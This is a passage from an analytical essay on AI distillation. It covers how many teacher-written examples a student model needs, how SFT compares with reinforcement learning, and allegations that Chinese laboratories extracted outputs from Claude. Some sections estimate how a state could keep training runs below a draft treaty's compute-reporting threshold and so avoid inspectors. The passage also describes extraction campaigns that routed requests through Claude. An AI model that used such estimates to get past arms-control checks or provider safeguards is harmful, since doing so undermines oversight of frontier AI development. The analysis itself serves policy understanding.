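R1-Distill is excellent at maths and programming but poor at chat, where the ordinary version of Qwen2.5 does far better. R1-Distill started from the plain pretrained model, so it had none of Alibaba's tuning as an assistant, and DeepSeek's 178,000 general examples did not make up for that. The Olmo 3 column shows the model after SFT and before any RL. It does well in all areas, but it also started from a different pretrained model.

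The Olmo team tested the effect of adding data more directly. They trained a model on 100,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, an open collection of maths, code and science, then added up to 100,000 examples of one other kind at a time and retrained. Adding instruction-following examples raised the IFEval score from 35.7% to 70.4%, and adding real chat requests raised the AlpacaEval score from 19.0% to 38.5%. Neither addition changed the maths score by more than a point. The instruction-following examples also lowered a coding score from 35.4% to 25.0%, so adding one kind of data can hurt performance on another kind of task.

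This is good evidence that different skills need different examples. It is weaker evidence that the total number of examples must be large, because the added sets were all large and a thousand instruction examples might have produced much of the same gain. Fifty skills at a thousand examples each would come to 50,000, well short of a million.

### How large current datasets are

The final SFT set for Olmo 3 32B has 2,253,916 examples:

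| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Maths and science | 956,813 |
| Code | 669,352 |
| Chat and instruction following | 439,108 |
| Multilingual | 97,156 |
| Safety | 86,224 |
| Other | 5,263 |

Many of these examples share a prompt. The largest part, 753,000 maths examples, has up to sixteen solutions to each problem, which implies about 47,000 problems. Most of the code examples also come from up to sixteen attempts per task, with tests to remove the wrong ones. If every repeated prompt appears sixteen times, the set has roughly 930,000 distinct prompts.

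In February 2026, Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3 and writes Interconnects, put the set at 20 billion tokens, or nearly 9,000 per example. Lambert considered a set ten times larger very reasonable, and thought the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic had attributed to DeepSeek were only a small start. In August, Lambert (2026) wrote in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that SFT sets usually contain on the order of a million prompts with high-quality answers, and that the prompts are now often harder to get than the answers. This fits the Olmo 3 data, for which the team got sixteen answers to one maths problem instead of finding sixteen problems.

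The student also reads teacher-written text outside the SFT set. Between pretraining and SFT, Olmo 3 went through a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, in which Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included reasoning traces and instruction data. While preparing this stage, they had Qwen3-32B rewrite a collection of mathematical text, which produced 5.6 billion tokens, more than DeepSeek's entire set of 800,000 examples contains. Estimates of the needed volume based on SFT sets alone will therefore be too low for a model like this.

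### Are a million examples necessary, or just cheap?

A sceptic could reply that developers use a million examples because they can, and that far fewer would do. DeepSeek's data fits this explanation well. The company had already made the 800,000 examples to train R1, and it reused them for its six students. Creating its SFT data took 5,000 GPU-hours, or about $10,000 at rental prices, out of $294,000 for all of R1's post-training. At that price, DeepSeek had little reason to test whether 80,000 examples would have been enough. Muennighoff and colleagues called it an open question whether 1,000 could match the result.

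The argument works less well for Olmo 3. According to Interconnects, the team used millions of GPU-hours to produce synthetic data, which it could do only with research credits for a supercomputer and a cloud service, because it lacked the equivalent in chips or cash. Those hours covered more than the SFT set, but an organisation in this position had a strong reason to use less data if it could.

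The team was willing to use less data where less worked better. After SFT, Olmo 3 went through preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Ettinger and colleagues optimised the number of pairs and found it important to stop early. They also knew that 100,000 SFT examples gave strong results on the main reasoning tests, because their experiments used a set of that size as the baseline. They still trained the final model on more than two million. This evidence is only circumstantial, and controlled comparisons of dataset size are a better test, but it counts against the idea that they used so many examples out of habit.

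More imitation eventually stopped helping Olmo 3. When Ettinger and colleagues continued SFT on traces from Qwen3-32B, the model got worse, and they concluded that it was close to saturation on learning from imitation. A stronger teacher might not have solved this. Lambert reports that the Olmo and OpenThoughts teams have struggled to switch to the strongest available teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising model. Muennighoff and colleagues got worse results for s1 with Claude 3.7 as the teacher than with R1. A dataset ten times larger would probably have to cover new kinds of tasks to be worth its cost.

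About a million examples is therefore a reasonable estimate for building a general-purpose model with modern methods, but it is too high for teaching a single skill, because most of those examples would cover other skills.

### Traffic and training compute at this scale

Collecting a general-purpose set from a commercial provider would produce a lot of traffic. Spread over a year, with one query per example, DeepSeek's 800,000 examples come to 2,200 exchanges and 12 million written tokens a day. That is the output of about 590 of the hypothetical agent tasks described earlier, more than twice what a larger company might use in a day. Olmo 3's 20 billion tokens would take 55 million a day. A collector who discards wrong answers would need several times as much. These volumes are still possible, since Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges, about twenty times the number needed for DeepSeek's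 set.

Training on such a set could still fall below the $10^{22}$ operations at which MIRI's draft treaty requires a report. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, training a 32B student for two or three passes over DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens takes about $2 \times 10^{21}$ operations. Two passes over Olmo 3's set take $7.7 \times 10^{21}$, just under the reporting threshold. A set ten times larger, which Lambert considered reasonable, would exceed the threshold in a single pass, so inspectors would have a second chance to notice the project.

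But a state that wants a general-purpose model has little reason to send a provider this much traffic. QwQ-32B and R1, which wrote most of Olmo 3's new SFT answers, are free to download, and so is the finished dataset. A closed model is worth querying for abilities that the open ones lack. Lambert's example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. A developer could collect some physics prompts, have a frontier model answer them, and use the results for a first round of SFT.

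A set like that could be small. DeepSeek's data included only 10,124 science examples, although the students also trained on a lot of maths data. Collecting that many examples of the same length over a year, with one query each, would take 28 queries and 137,000 output tokens a day, about as much as one busy developer uses.

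## The case that no volume of teacher output is enough by itself

On the third view, teacher text can change a student a great deal, but more of it won't bring the student to frontier capability. The remaining capability has to come from pretraining and from reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts. This argument is older than reasoning models, and its best-known early version turned out to be partly right.

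### An early test with ChatGPT

In early 2023, developers were tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers and announcing that these models nearly matched it. The makers of one such model, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested these claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained students with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on between 300,000 and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT text. For the broad version of the dataset, they used conversations that people had already posted online, so they did not have to query ChatGPT.

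About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70% of the students' answers as equal or better. But on benchmarks of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, adding more of the broad data brought little improvement, and some scores fell.

The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, Meta's LLaMA did the same 13% of the time before tuning, 50% after 20 million tokens and 81% after 150 million. A second answer from ChatGPT itself was also a list 83% of the time. The crowd workers had rated confident, well-organised answers highly and missed the factual errors.

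Narrow imitation worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs modeled on Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31 on this test.

| Student | Before training | After broad ChatGPT data | After 6,000 narrow examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Six thousand short answers can't contain much of Wikipedia, so the students probably learned how to use facts they already had. This fits Gudibande and colleagues' view that fine-tuning is a lightweight way to get a model to draw on its own knowledge. They found that scores rose steadily with the size of the base model but not with the amount of imitation data, and concluded that open developers should build better base models instead of copying ChatGPT.

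They thought that training on a very large and varied dataset, closer to the scale of pretraining, might produce a model that matched ChatGPT, but they weren't sure that anyone could or should collect that much data. They also acknowledged that they had tried only simple ways of collecting data and had not used ChatGPT to guide reinforcement learning.

### What the reasoning results overturned

The 2025 results refuted the claim that imitation does little for problem solving. s1 nearly doubled its student's AIME 2024 score with about a thirtieth of the tokens in the 2023 study's largest dataset, so a lack of data can't have been the main obstacle in 2023.

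Two other things had changed. The new teachers' text included long step-by-step reasoning, whereas ChatGPT had given only finished answers, and the new students had seen far more mathematics and code in pretraining. LIMO's poor result with an older Qwen model suggests that the change in pretraining mattered a great deal.

So the other half of the 2023 conclusion, that the base model sets the limit, still holds. DeepSeek's six students learned from the same text, yet their scores on science questions differed widely. The new results also do less to challenge what the 2023 study found about facts, because working for longer helps a student solve a maths problem but won't supply a date it never learned.

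### Why reinforcement learning needs the student's own attempts

Nathan Lambert made the modern version of this argument in August 2026. In Lambert's account, SFT on a teacher's reasoning seeds a behaviour in the student, but the developer still has to generate and filter more data and run extensive RL. Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important because RL now accounts for a larger share of a finished model's performance. In July, in *Open models recap*, a podcast with Florian Brand, Lambert said that SFT on a million agent trajectories from Claude or GPT would have done much more to bring a student near the frontier in earlier years than it would now.

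The mathematics of RL shows why a file of teacher answers can't simply replace that stage. In a basic version, training moves the student's parameters in the direction

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q,\; y\sim P_S(\cdot\mid q;\,\theta)}\left[A(q,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_S(y\mid q;\,\theta)\right]$$

$J$ is the student's average score, and $A$ is how much better an attempt $y$ at question $q$ scored than the student's average on that question. Here the current student generates $y$, whereas in the SFT formula $y$ came from the collected file $\mathcal{D}$.

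Suppose the student tries a problem sixteen times and gets it right four times, scoring one point for each correct answer and zero for each wrong one. The average score is 0.25, so $A$, the score minus the average, is 0.75 for each correct attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, so the student learns from its own recurring errors. Output from a teacher that doesn't make those errors contains no examples of them.

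If all sixteen attempts fail, $A$ is zero for all of them and the student learns nothing from the problem. Teacher text is most useful here, because a few good demonstrations can get the student to succeed occasionally, and RL can then start. After that, ten times as many demonstrations may add much less than the first few did.

In principle, a developer could use the teacher's answers in this formula and correct for the student not having written them by weighting each answer by the student's probability for it divided by the teacher's. This correction fails for long answers. If the student gave every token 80% of the probability the teacher gave it, the weight on a 5,000-token answer would be $0.8^{5000}$, or about $10^{-485}$. Most APIs don't reveal the teacher's probabilities anyway. Interconnects points out that generating the attempts uses most of the compute in RL, and the student's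 developer has to supply it.

The American company Thinking Machines released a model called Inkling in July 2026. The company had used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). It then ran RL with something like 20 to 40 million attempts, a figure Lambert gave from memory. Even so, Lambert called Inkling's scores decent but short of the frontier.

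### Could the teacher help with the RL as well?

The student has to generate the attempts, but another model can score them. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in July that RL makes distillation more important, because a strong model can grade the student's work. Lambert replied that grading tens of millions of attempts with a top American model would be extremely expensive and slow, and might be no better than using one's own grader.

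Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest generally available model at the time, cost $50 per million output tokens. If it wrote a 500-token verdict on each of 30 million attempts, the verdicts would cost about $750,000. It would also have to read 1.5 trillion tokens if each attempt were 50,000 tokens long. Traffic on this scale is possible, since 30 million requests is well below the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba over three months.

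Lambert's reply also leaves out the problems a student trains on, though Lambert says that prompts with carefully designed RL environments are now among the hardest things to get. An environment is the setting an agent works in, such as a code repository with tests that check whether it has succeeded. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that Alibaba used Claude to help develop its RL environments. Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) used Claude to judge outputs, write tasks and implement tests. A model can make thousands of attempts in one good environment, so a fairly small amount of teacher output could affect a lot of training.

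This weakens the third view but doesn't refute it, because a teacher can help with every part of RL except the part that uses the most compute.

### When a better teacher doesn't make a better student

A different limit applies even before RL begins. The Olmo and OpenThoughts teams had trouble with stronger teachers, which suggests that a developer can't reliably improve a student by querying the best model available. Even if an API revealed Claude's or Gemini's full reasoning, Lambert wouldn't know whether training Olmo on it would make Olmo smarter.

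Nobody has a good explanation. Lambert suggested that students like Olmo may have already learned so much from Qwen text before SFT that they have trouble absorbing another teacher's style. If so, a developer would have to redo an earlier stage of training, and more queries to the new teacher wouldn't help. There are counterexamples, such as s1, which improved when its teacher changed from Gemini to R1. But if a student learns no more from a closed frontier model than from a free one, its developer has no reason to query the closed model.

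Lambert and Brand also pointed to open models that anyone can query privately. If teacher text were sufficient, other developers could match GLM-5.2, Z.ai's strong open model, by collecting as many of its answers as they liked, but SFT alone hasn't let them do that. The comparison is imperfect because most of those developers also have weaker base models, but it still counts against the view that providers' query limits are the only obstacle.

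Teacher output can still help. Lambert put the benefit at a few months of progress in a specific domain. In February, Interconnects had said that the text from the two largest campaigns known at the time could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but doubted that distillation was a crucial factor for the Chinese laboratories.

### How much computing can distillation replace?

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably can't keep up. They could invent better methods or copy the leaders' methods, but the leaders can do both too. Training on the leaders' outputs looks the most promising because it helps followers more than leaders. Epoch AI guesses that it might cut the computing needed several-fold, but not tenfold.

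The evidence behind this guess is thin, as Epoch AI says. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but only partly because of distillation. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is a distilled model that probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, and it lost to GPT-5 in only 56% of human comparisons. However, small models like it do worse on tests that need a lot of knowledge. Savings can be much larger for a narrow ability. Epoch AI also expects followers to need their own large-scale RL.

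A state under an arms-control agreement would be in a somewhat better position than these companies. Epoch AI observes that a follower needs perhaps three months for a new training run, during which the leaders improve. An agreement that stopped frontier training would also stop the leaders, so the state could take as long as it liked.

### The American agencies' view

The FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, take nearly the opposite position from Lambert. Their September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models, and calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy. The agencies add that companies doing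 this develop models much faster and more cheaply.

They infer its importance mainly from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale shows how much the companies wanted the data, but not how much better their models became. Billions of tokens is also an ordinary amount of post-training data. Olmo 3's SFT set, for example, has 20 billion. To show that distillation was the core, someone would have to train similar models with and without the American text, which nobody outside the companies could easily do. Brand doubted that anyone would ever publish such a comparison, because it would reveal how the developer got the data.

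Some of the advisory's details are also hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Those two models came out in August and September 2025, after the stated period and more than six months after R1. They could have contributed only to later updates of V3.

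Anthropic's own research supports the agencies more directly. The company found that distillation can significantly improve agent work, coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges contain little on those subjects. Both findings count against the third view, especially the second, which implies that general reasoning carries over to those subjects. But Anthropic gave no sample sizes or scores, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

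### Did Claude Fable 5 help to train Kimi K3?

The sharpest disagreement is about Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from Moonshot that came close to the best American models on some tasks. On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had targeted Fable 5 with large-scale distillation. Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3, according to Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, and researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot had had time to use them. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the allegation, saying Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. Lambert thinks the timeline means Fable likely had no impact on K3.

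Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, made the same point as a joke. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, quotes him giving the release dates as 1 July for Fable and 15 July for K3, and suggesting a world record for training a frontier model in 15 days. But Anthropic had first launched Fable on 9 June, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw it on 12 June, and it returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). With 16 July as K3's release date, Moonshot had 37 days from Fable's launch, and Fable was available for about 18 of them.

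That is far too short to pretrain a model of K3's size, and it leaves little time to collect a large SFT set, train on it and then complete a long RL run. It is long enough to add a small set of Fable's answers near the end of training. Fable is therefore very unlikely to explain K3's general ability, though a minor contribution is possible.

Anthropic, which had the logs, has not reported a case of Moonshot distilling Fable. Its September report covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and the only distillation case in it that involved Fable was Zhipu's. Zhipu gave up on Fable after Anthropic's cyber safeguards degraded the results. When Moonshot secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude, most went to Opus, an older line of models. The agencies may have information that Anthropic lacks, but Anthropic had every reason to mention a Fable case against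 Moonshot if it had found one.

The evidence that Moonshot used other Claude models is much better. In February, Anthropic matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and described attempts to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Kimi K2.5, released in January, sometimes called itself Claude, which a model can learn to do by training on Claude's text. Lambert also believes Chinese laboratories use models like Opus for some of their SFT data. So K3 may well have benefited from Claude even if it got nothing from Fable.

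### The denials

When Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* covered Anthropic's February accusations, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax had issued no official statement countering them. Xian's reply in July came from an individual employee. A Chinese government spokesperson did respond, saying in the Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (27 July 2026) that the American accusations lacked any actual evidence and ignored the "extremely short interval" between the two countries' releases. The timing argument has some force for Fable but none for Opus models that had been available for months.

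The ministry responded again on 9 September, calling the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It also defended distillation as a common and neutral technique, and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. Thinking Machines' use of Kimi K2.5 is an example of an American company learning from a Chinese model, although Moonshot had released that model openly. The denial is incomplete, because the ministry disputed the American description of the practice more than the practice itself.

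### What chip inspectors could see

If the third view is right, a state with a file of teacher answers still has to run RL on its own chips. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token, and training on it takes another six. A run that gave a 32-billion-parameter student 30 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each would therefore need about $8 \times 10^{22}$ operations. That is eight times the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, and inspectors would have a good chance of noticing the run even if the provider had noticed nothing.

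A state could avoid much of this by starting with an open model that has already been through RL. It would need teacher text and further RL only for the abilities the open model lacked. A run of 300,000 attempts in one field would take about $8 \times 10^{20}$ operations, well below the threshold. The few months' gain that Lambert estimates in a specific domain may be modest for a company selling a general assistant, but it could matter much more to a government that wanted only one capability.

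## Whether a small dataset teaches a skill or brings out one the student had

The results of s1 and LIMO have two explanations. Either the student could already do the mathematics, and the examples only got it to work at length and check itself, or it learned to do something from the teacher that it couldn't do before. If a thousand examples only bring out an ability the student already has, that number is a poor guide to how many a state would need to teach its student an ability it lacks.

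The two cases can look identical at the start. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), which proposes a measure in bits of what a model learns from its training data, points out that a latent ability may be indistinguishable from an absent one if testers look only at what a model does by default. The two explanations do make different predictions about other tests:

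| Test | If the examples bring out an ability | If they teach one |
|---|---|---|
| Give the same examples to a weaker student | Much smaller gain | Similar or larger gain, since there is more to learn |
| Look at problems the student never solved in many attempts | Still unsolved | Some become solvable |
| Put wrong steps in the traces | Little harm | Serious harm |

For the middle test, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model with a $p$ of only 1% has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) call a model's average $p$ its accuracy and its pass@k at large $k$ its capability. They note that a language model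 gives every possible answer some probability, so saying it "never" solves a problem can only mean that it doesn't in a practical number of attempts.

### Training on damaged traces

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, took 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and damaged them in various ways. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the same student as in s1, on each version of the traces. The table gives the student's average score on four maths tests for each version.

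| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (student as released) | 56.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Other traces, all with wrong answers | 63.1 |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| Steps deleted, leaving only the final write-up | 49.5 |
| Steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

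Li, Cao and colleagues concluded that the structure of the reasoning matters and the content of individual steps hardly does. When 70% of the digits in the training text were random, the student still kept more than half of its gain. It must have known the arithmetic already, because such text could not have taught it.

The conclusion is a little too strong. Correct traces raised the average by 9.6 points, so losing 3.2 points with wrong answers removes a third of the gain. The collapse with fully random digits also shows that a student will learn bad content if it sees nothing else.

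The student also learned a bad habit from the shuffled traces. More than 92% of its responses opened with a phrase like "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. So even when a student already has the mathematical ability, the examples teach it how to organise a long attempt, which is one general method that a few thousand examples can cover.

*The Emperor's New Reasoning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on just ten ordinary worked solutions, without the long self-checking of a reasoning model. This raised the student's average on five maths tests from 37.8% to 64.0%. Ten solutions with wrong answers raised it to 62.6%, while ten bare answers with no working cut it to 8.3%. With up to 2,500 examples from each source, the student did no better than with ten from each. A model fresh from pretraining may know how to solve a problem but not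 how to set out the solution, so some of this gain probably isn't better reasoning.

Kopiczko and colleagues found that traces with wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones, which also suggests that a small dataset brings out a skill the student already had. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) extends this finding to on-policy distillation, where the teacher only scores the student's own text. A good teacher remained useful on problems it couldn't solve, and training on those problems produced slightly larger gains than training on problems it could solve.

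### Weaker and smaller students

Yang and colleagues gave the same ten examples to other models that had only been pretrained. The last column shows scores for the version of each model that its developer had tuned with much more extensive methods. All scores are averages over six maths tests.

| Student | Before | After ten examples | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.5 | 57.3 | 61.0 |
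| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.4 | 53.0 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6 | 11.2 | 38.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 9.9 | 10.2 | 37.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7 | 3.9 | 15.8 |

This is what the first explanation predicts. But the last column shows that Llama and DeepSeek-Math could do much better than they did with ten examples, so a small dataset can fail on a student that a larger one would greatly improve.

Size matters as well as family. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on answers to 7,500 maths problems, once with long reasoning traces and once with short solutions. These are some of their averages over five maths tests:

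| Student | Long traces | Short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 |

Every student with 3 billion parameters or fewer did worse with the long traces than with short solutions. The gap was much smaller for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had specialised in maths, so Li, Yue and colleagues suspect that small models lack the subject knowledge needed to learn from long traces. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 45.9% when trained on a mix of one long trace to every four short solutions, higher than with either kind alone.

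Too little training may explain part of the problem. The small students made only two passes over the data, and Kopiczko and colleagues found that a student needs many passes before it reliably finishes long answers. DeepSeek's 1.5B student, which started from the maths-specialised model, reached 28.9% on AIME 2024 after training on 800,000 examples. This suggests that small students can learn from long traces, but they may need a good starting model and a lot of data.

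In another experiment, Li, Cao and colleagues trained eight students on 17,000 examples from R1, and seven improved noticeably. On a set of olympiad problems, one attempt by a trained student was about as good as the best of 2 to 16 attempts by the same student before training. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of the problems even with eight attempts, and it gained very little. A developer can therefore estimate the gain in advance by sampling the student repeatedly, without querying the teacher.

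### Problems the student could not solve before

*Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sorted the thirty AIME 2024 problems by difficulty. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct averaged about 10% on the medium problems and failed all eight attempts at half of them. After training on about 1,000 traces from R1, it averaged around 90% on the same problems.

Eight failures don't prove that the student lacked the ability, or that the training taught it. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail eight times in a row in two cases out of three. Problems from any branch of mathematics also worked equally well, provided there were at least 500 traces, which would be odd if the student were learning the mathematics in them.

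On the hard problems, students trained on about 1,000 examples averaged only 25% accuracy. Sun and colleagues broke one of these, a geometry problem, into four steps and tested each separately. The student model s1.1 could do every step but was unreliable on the last, with success rates of 100%, 100%, 87.5% and 37.5%. The product of these rates is 33%, close to its 37.5% success rate on the whole problem.

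The effect grows quickly with length. A student that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete about 1% of twenty-step problems. At 98% per step, it will complete 67% of them. The student can improve this much without learning any new steps, so a large jump in score could mean either that the dataset taught a skill or that it brought out one the student had. The hardest AIME problems differ because they needed unusual ideas, and all the models struggled with them.

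### The argument about reinforcement learning

RL makes a good comparison because it adds no teacher text. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL on pass@$k$, the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them on every benchmark with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, an original 32B model was about nine points ahead of its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, without extending what it can solve.

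Distillation did extend it, as DeepSeek's 7B student outscored its starting model at every number of attempts. If this contrast with RL holds in general, it counts against the third view, that RL supplies what teacher text can't.

There are reasons to doubt that it does. Yue and colleagues used 2,000 training problems in their own runs, while Inkling's training used tens of millions of attempts, and they left open whether larger runs would change the result. They also called for tests on agents that interact with an environment over many turns. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) addresses that question and distinguishes solving new problems from solving old ones more reliably. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues in its title, at least for RL that follows a curriculum.

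Kim and colleagues reproduced the main result with small models but found a complication. When they trained a 1.5B model on its own correct answers, its test accuracy rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they trained it on answers from a version of itself that had been through RL, accuracy rose to 74.2%. RL had therefore done more than select from the original model's correct answers, because it had produced better ones.

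Kim and colleagues also tested when distillation lets a student solve new problems. They took the questions that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had answered correctly at least once in 256 attempts, collected correct answers from QwQ-32B, and trained the student on those. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but its advantage over the untrained model disappeared when both had enough attempts. DeepSeek's 1.5B student, which started from the same model, kept its advantage, solving 70.0% of the AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts. The untrained model solved 56.7% and had solved no more after 512 attempts. Kim and colleagues concluded that distillation extends capability only when the teacher's text contains knowledge the student lacks.

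The experiment supports a weaker conclusion because the untrained model had solved 97% of the training questions at least once, so excluding the rest removed only about 200 of 7,500. The two students differed mainly because one was trained on at most 29,000 answers to fairly easy questions and the other on 800,000 answers to a much wider range. Easy examples don't seem to extend what a student can solve, and DeepSeek's data did, but the experiment doesn't show whether knowledge, difficulty or quantity explains the difference.

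### Teaching a method and teaching facts

In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) avoided this uncertainty by inventing the subject matter. The facts were tables that map each pair of digits to a random third digit, so a model has to memorise every entry. The skill was combining results from the tables. They first trained each student on twenty tables and on applying them in sequence. One teacher had also learned five more tables. Another could solve problems with separate branches by keeping the intermediate results and joining them at the end.

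After on-policy distillation from the second teacher, the students solved 79% of branching problems with arrangements they had never seen, compared with under 1% for a control group. This counts as teaching a skill, although the students built it from facts they already had. New facts transferred poorly. Students of the other teacher answered only 13% of questions about the five new tables.

The training objective caused most of this difference. On-policy distillation usually weights each correction by the probability the student gives the token, so training barely raises the probability of a correct answer that the student considers very unlikely. When Tang and Yang weighted the corrections by the teacher's probabilities instead, accuracy on the new facts rose from 11% to 54% in one student and from 33% to 94% in another. Ordinary SFT on teacher text also directly raises the probability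 of the teacher's tokens, so a state using it could teach a student facts.

However, a few hundred demonstrations may be enough to teach a method whose parts the student knows, while the amount of text needed to teach unfamiliar facts grows with their number. The branching skill generalised to new arrangements, whereas no entry in a random table could help a student guess another. Real facts are less arbitrary, but a collector still needs text that contains most of the facts it wants.

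### Eight hundred new examples after 800,000 old ones

In August 2025, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling Law*, reported excellent results from about 800 examples. Their method had four steps:

1. They tried out four teachers by training the student on one answer from each to every question in s1K, and chose QwQ-32B, which wasn't the strongest model but gave the best student.
2. They collected several answers to each question and removed those that were wrong, badly formatted or too long.
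3. They dropped the questions the student found easy, which left 237.
4. For each remaining question, they kept the answers that differed most from one another, which made 965 examples.

The student improved from 65.6% to 81.9% on AIME 2024 and from 53.5% to 77.3% on AIME 2025, outscoring its teacher on both. A final version trained on just over 800 maths and coding examples did similarly well. The project collected more teacher answers than it used for training, because trying out the four teachers alone took about 4,000.

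The student was R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which had already learned from DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. The 965 new examples contain about 12 million tokens, or 0.3% of the 4.3 billion in DeepSeek's set. Counting only the new examples leaves out the student's inherited teacher data, meaning all the text by other models that it learned from before this distillation.

Wu and colleagues also used the same 1,000 QwQ answers to train two student models that hadn't been through DeepSeek's training. One was Microsoft's phi-4.

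| Student | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | AIME 2025 before | AIME 2025 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 65.6 | 79.6 | 53.5 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17.5 | 67.5 | 10.0 | 61.0 |
| phi-4 | 17.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 | 41.7 |

The students in the first two rows come from the same family and have the same size, so the difference between their scores, about 12 points on each exam, roughly measures the effect of the inherited data. DeepSeek's examples therefore helped, and the final scores in *Beyond Scaling Law* aren't evidence that 800 examples are enough by themselves.

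But the second row is also good evidence for small datasets. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, trained on 1,000 answers from QwQ, scored higher on both exams than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was trained on 800,000 from R1. For competition maths, a well-matched teacher seems to have helped more than hundreds of times as much text.

phi-4 had the same score as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on AIME 2024 before training and ended 17 points behind it. A student's score before training is therefore a poor guide to what it will gain, which is why repeated sampling is a better test.

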